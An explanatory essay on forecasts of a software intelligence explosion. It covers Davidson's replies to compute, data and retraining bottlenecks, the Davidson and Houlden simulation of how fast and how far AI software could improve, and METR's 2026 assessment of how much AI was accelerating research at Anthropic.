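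Davidson's best answer is that the relevant input is experiments, not chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs grow together and the full value of r applies. A sceptic might reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed.

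Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing power and staff from 2014 to 2024. If these companies used much more computing power per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements, inputs that each need the other.

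Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of about 2.6 when they measured research compute directly, so labour could readily replace chips. The elasticity was about −0.1 when they instead counted how many experiments each company could run at near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is within the margin of error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

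They lean towards the second result, but it depends on a very rough assumption. They had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This comes close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, whereas Davidson's reply depends on that number having fallen. The study therefore does little to settle the disagreement.

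Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%, by which he meant effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year with no additional hardware. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil now gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Erdil's has a deadline and isn't limited to software, but he clearly doesn't consider an explosion far-fetched.

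### The time it takes to train new models

The months it takes to train a leading model could also hold an explosion back, especially if each generation can design only a slightly better successor.

Eth and Davidson propose two ways to reduce the delay from retraining. The first is to improve AI without training a new model from scratch, through better prompts, better tools, short periods of fine-tuning or changes to parts of an existing model. The second is to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The developer could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable. If developers repeated this with each generation, training times would keep shrinking. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

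The second workaround sacrifices some capability for speed. It also works only if efficiency keeps improving by large factors from one generation to the next, so it can't help if the explosion is already weak for other reasons.

### Running out of human data

Davidson answered another objection in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* (2026). The objection was that AI has improved by training on rapidly growing amounts of data, much of it written by people, and that neither the amount nor the quality of that data can keep rising as it has.

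He isn't worried about the amount of data, because better software achieves the same abilities with less data and computing power, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. Quality is more of a problem. Developers now improve their data by filtering the internet, paying experts for demonstrations and building training exercises out of software that people wrote. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore computing power.

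AI might also be worse than human researchers at using techniques it has just invented, even if it matches them on existing ones. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They understand current techniques partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, and nothing similar will exist for a technique that an AI has just invented. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". AI could overcome it by writing large amounts of practice material or by learning to learn from fewer examples.

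Davidson expects these problems to slow every step, but not to stop later steps from being faster than earlier ones. In his example of an explosion, data problems mean that getting from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI takes six months instead of four, and getting from there to superintelligence takes a month and a half instead of one month. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

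This works only if the handicap stays the same. If each improvement in data is harder to produce than the last, r falls and the acceleration may not happen. Davidson admits that better data may account for much of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms, and that forecasts like his are too aggressive if such gains become much harder to find. A reader of the article similarly suggested that acceleration may be impossible until AI can learn from as few examples as people do, because good judgement about which experiments to run has to keep up with a changing field.

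Davidson is less confident about the period before the explosion. He thinks a shortage of data on how researchers work might significantly delay ASARA. After the explosion, he expects AI to learn to automate most work in competitive industries within about a year. By then it should need no more examples than a human does, and if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from.

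### Algorithms that only pay off at large scale

Some important inventions are of little use in small models. Davidson and his Forethought colleague James Tillman discuss two of them in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a November 2026 podcast episode. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text.

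Growing computing power has repeatedly made new algorithms worthwhile, and researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out. Automated researchers with small experiment budgets might also reject an idea that would have worked in a larger model. This weakens the reply that small experiments would be enough for them.

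In his article on data, Davidson concedes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, and he writes that it "could very plausibly block" a software intelligence explosion. He treats this as a compute problem rather than a data problem. Halving Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of 1.2 gives 0.6, well within the range where progress would fizzle out. The 2025 range of 0.5 to 2 already partly accounts for this effect, so halving that range too would be a mistake.

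Better measurements could narrow the uncertainty. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets, testing algorithms at different scales, and separating the gains due to data from those due to algorithms. AI companies already have much of the relevant information, and Davidson and Tillman discuss the case for making it public.

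## How large a software intelligence explosion would be, and the 2026 update

A software intelligence explosion could be modest or enormous, depending on how fast progress becomes and how long it lasts before software nears its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated both with a simple simulation.

The simulation starts when a developer deploys ASARA, and the stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Davidson and Houlden had to pick a definition of ASARA, because a company could automate all its research with AI slightly better than its staff or with a million far better systems. Their ASARA can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or to understand what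 the AI has done.

Each run draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The least important parameter is p, the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour suddenly doubles. If p is 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress about 23% faster.

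The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because experiments still need chips, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In a simple economic model with equal weight on labour and computing power, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed gave estimates equivalent to about 10 when asked for the whole effect and about 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements.

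### How the estimate of r went from 1.4 to 1.2

The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and goes through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | Data on computer vision |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable (×2) | 2.8 | Judgement between two rough measurements |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains (×1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
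| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing (×9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured rates, with a judgement about why they differ |
| Software becomes harder to improve before ASARA arrives (−0.5) | 1.2 | Extrapolation from a guessed limit |

The simulation counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The first adjustment is needed because doubling training efficiency lets a developer train a smarter model, which may be more useful than twice as many copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 software doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

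The factor of 9/16 is Epoch AI's doubling time for image recognition, nine months, divided by OpenAI's, 16 months. OpenAI's figure measures only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to algorithms that help only on larger hardware. The estimate of 1.2 therefore already allows for such algorithms, and halving it to 0.6 because of them would count much of the same effect twice.

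For the last adjustment, they assume r falls linearly to zero as software advances by 10 OOMs. Three OOMs of progress by 2030 would therefore reduce r by 30%.

The result is sensitive to every step. Removing the 1.45 for fine-tuning and tools, which is pure judgement, lowers r to about 0.8, so progress slows down, while removing the 9/16 raises r to about 2.1. When Davidson and Houlden left out gains in capability and counted only how efficiently AI runs, they got an r of 1 to 2, which they took as support for their median. But they didn't apply the three downward adjustments to this estimate, which would lower it to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends on the value of gains in capability, which is one of the harder things to measure.

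They say progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial speed-up. This figure is the share of their assumed distribution for r that lies above 1. The distribution is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6, so an r between 0.5 and 1 is as likely as one between 1 and 2. The share above 1 is log(3.6/1) / log(3.6/0.4), or 58%. With a median of 1, it would have been 50%.

### How far software could improve

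Davidson and Houlden estimate the effective limits by comparing AI with the human brain. They estimate that a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to learn up to the age of 30, and assume that training ASARA takes 10^28. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, which they widen to a range of two to six.

The brain could also be far from optimal, and most of the possible gain would come from training on more data relative to the network's size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that language models learn most efficiently with about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. The brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting each second as one. If this rule applied to brains, a much smaller network with much more experience could do as well with four to five OOMs less training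 compute.

Other gains might come from better teaching material, learning algorithms that evolution did not produce, and copies that share their thoughts directly instead of talking. Together, the improvements on the brain total 4 to 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to match the brain gives 6 to 16. For comparison, they cite an Epoch AI finding that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by 2 OOMs in three years. They don't know of a much larger gain over any period.

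James Tillman doubts the part that relies on Chinchilla scaling. In Forethought's podcast episode on bottlenecks, he and Davidson discuss its implication that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. That stretches a rule about language models a long way, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a different one. Without the Chinchilla part, the remaining gains over the brain still come to between three and nine OOMs, because the cut from 14 to 10 had already removed most of what it added. The other items are also guesses, and some of them may overlap too.

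### The first doublings and the results

The time software takes to double changes with each doubling:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

After each doubling, the simulation lowers r by a fixed amount chosen so that it reaches zero at the effective limits.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling after ASARA takes about 11.4 days. The exponent is then 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second takes 3.4% less time, about 11.0 days. The third takes about 10.7 days and the fourth a little over 10. Progress begins to slow when r falls to 1, which happens once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, or just under two OOMs.

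At the medians, most of the extra speed comes from deploying ASARA, and the feedback afterwards adds little. If every doubling took 11.4 days, a year would contain 32 doublings, or eight years of software progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, so they would count this as four years of AI progress.

Across all the runs, they found the following chances:

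| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round the first column to about 60% and 20%. This 60% is different from their 60% chance of acceleration, since progress can slow down and still cover three years' worth in one. If every run had kept its initial speed for a year, 60% would have covered more than three years of progress and 17% more than ten, so the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other over a full year. The four-month figures do depend on acceleration, because at constant speed about a fifth of the runs would fit three years of progress into four months, and none would fit ten.

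Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Six years' worth of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Using estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden suggest that this increase could turn 30,000 automated researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed, each also much more capable.

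AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, describes a faster explosion. In its median forecast, AI goes from matching the best human programmers to being a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months. Davidson and Houlden treat the starting point as roughly ASARA and estimate the gap at six years of progress. Five months later, AI is superintelligent in every field. If those five months are worth another four years of progress, AI 2027 fits ten years of progress into 13 months. Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than that.

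They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. It assumes no new chips, which makes it conservative. It also assumes that increases in effective compute will keep improving capability as much as before, which may make it too aggressive, because AI might have to use a lot of computing power to create good training data. Because the model extrapolates smooth trends, it can't represent a radically new approach to AI, or a current approach that stops working soon after ASARA.

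The main version also leaves out the speed-up from AI that is not yet good enough to count as ASARA. In a variant where the speed-up grows over five years, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from about 20% to 32%, mainly because they start it with a higher r and more distant limits. They say their conclusion survives, though the increase is noticeable. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models hardly changes the results.

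### What METR measured at Anthropic

Davidson revised his views after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

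METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

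METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help competitors. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and analyses of specific bottlenecks, both directly relevant to Davidson's question.

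nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that the blogger still adds to, offers a different explanation. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Its acceleration might therefore be the same one-off gain arriving later, with little help from AI researchers. On this reading progress should continue at the new rate, whereas a growing contribution from AI should keep raising it. One year of noisy scores can't settle which is happening.

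If METR is right about the cause, AI must be multiplying Anthropic's research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) estimates the multiplier in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts. Computing power did not grow any faster, so software progress has to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimated about 12 times.

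In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the lowest value for the speed-up from fully automated research is 2. Anthropic may already have passed this with only part of the work automated, but not if all its models are improving only 1.4 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic could therefore be working twice as fast with AI's help and still lack the fully automated researchers that the simulation starts with.

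### How Davidson updated

In *Updates from METR report*, posted on 18 November, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards AI automating research sooner, because AI was already helping more, and improving faster, than he had expected. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which requires the feedback to keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. To explain the difference, he divides the feedback loop into three stages.

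Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage, in which more capable AI does more research. Anthropic's models had gained about two years' worth of progress on the index, much less than he would have expected to need for such a large increase in research labour. However, Cotra's estimate of that increase can't count as separate evidence about the next stage, because she assumes how much labour contributes relative to experiments.

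In the second stage, the additional labour increases total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents it. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson considers it more plausible that computing power limits progress to several times the current pace, and a doubling is too small to test that. The doubling is also weak evidence about algorithms that only help at larger scales, since Anthropic's training runs were still growing. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the details. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly.

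In the third stage, research effort makes AI more capable. If some of the acceleration happened because improvements had become easier to find, a given amount of effort achieves more than Davidson had thought, and he made a small update on this. The update should be larger for someone who attributes less of the acceleration to AI's labour, so a reader who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation could still become more confident in the third stage. The exception is if Anthropic also hired faster or expanded its experiments faster. METR's published finding on computing power concerns training runs, so it doesn't establish how quickly the experiments grew.

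Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress much faster, even if progress never accelerated after that.
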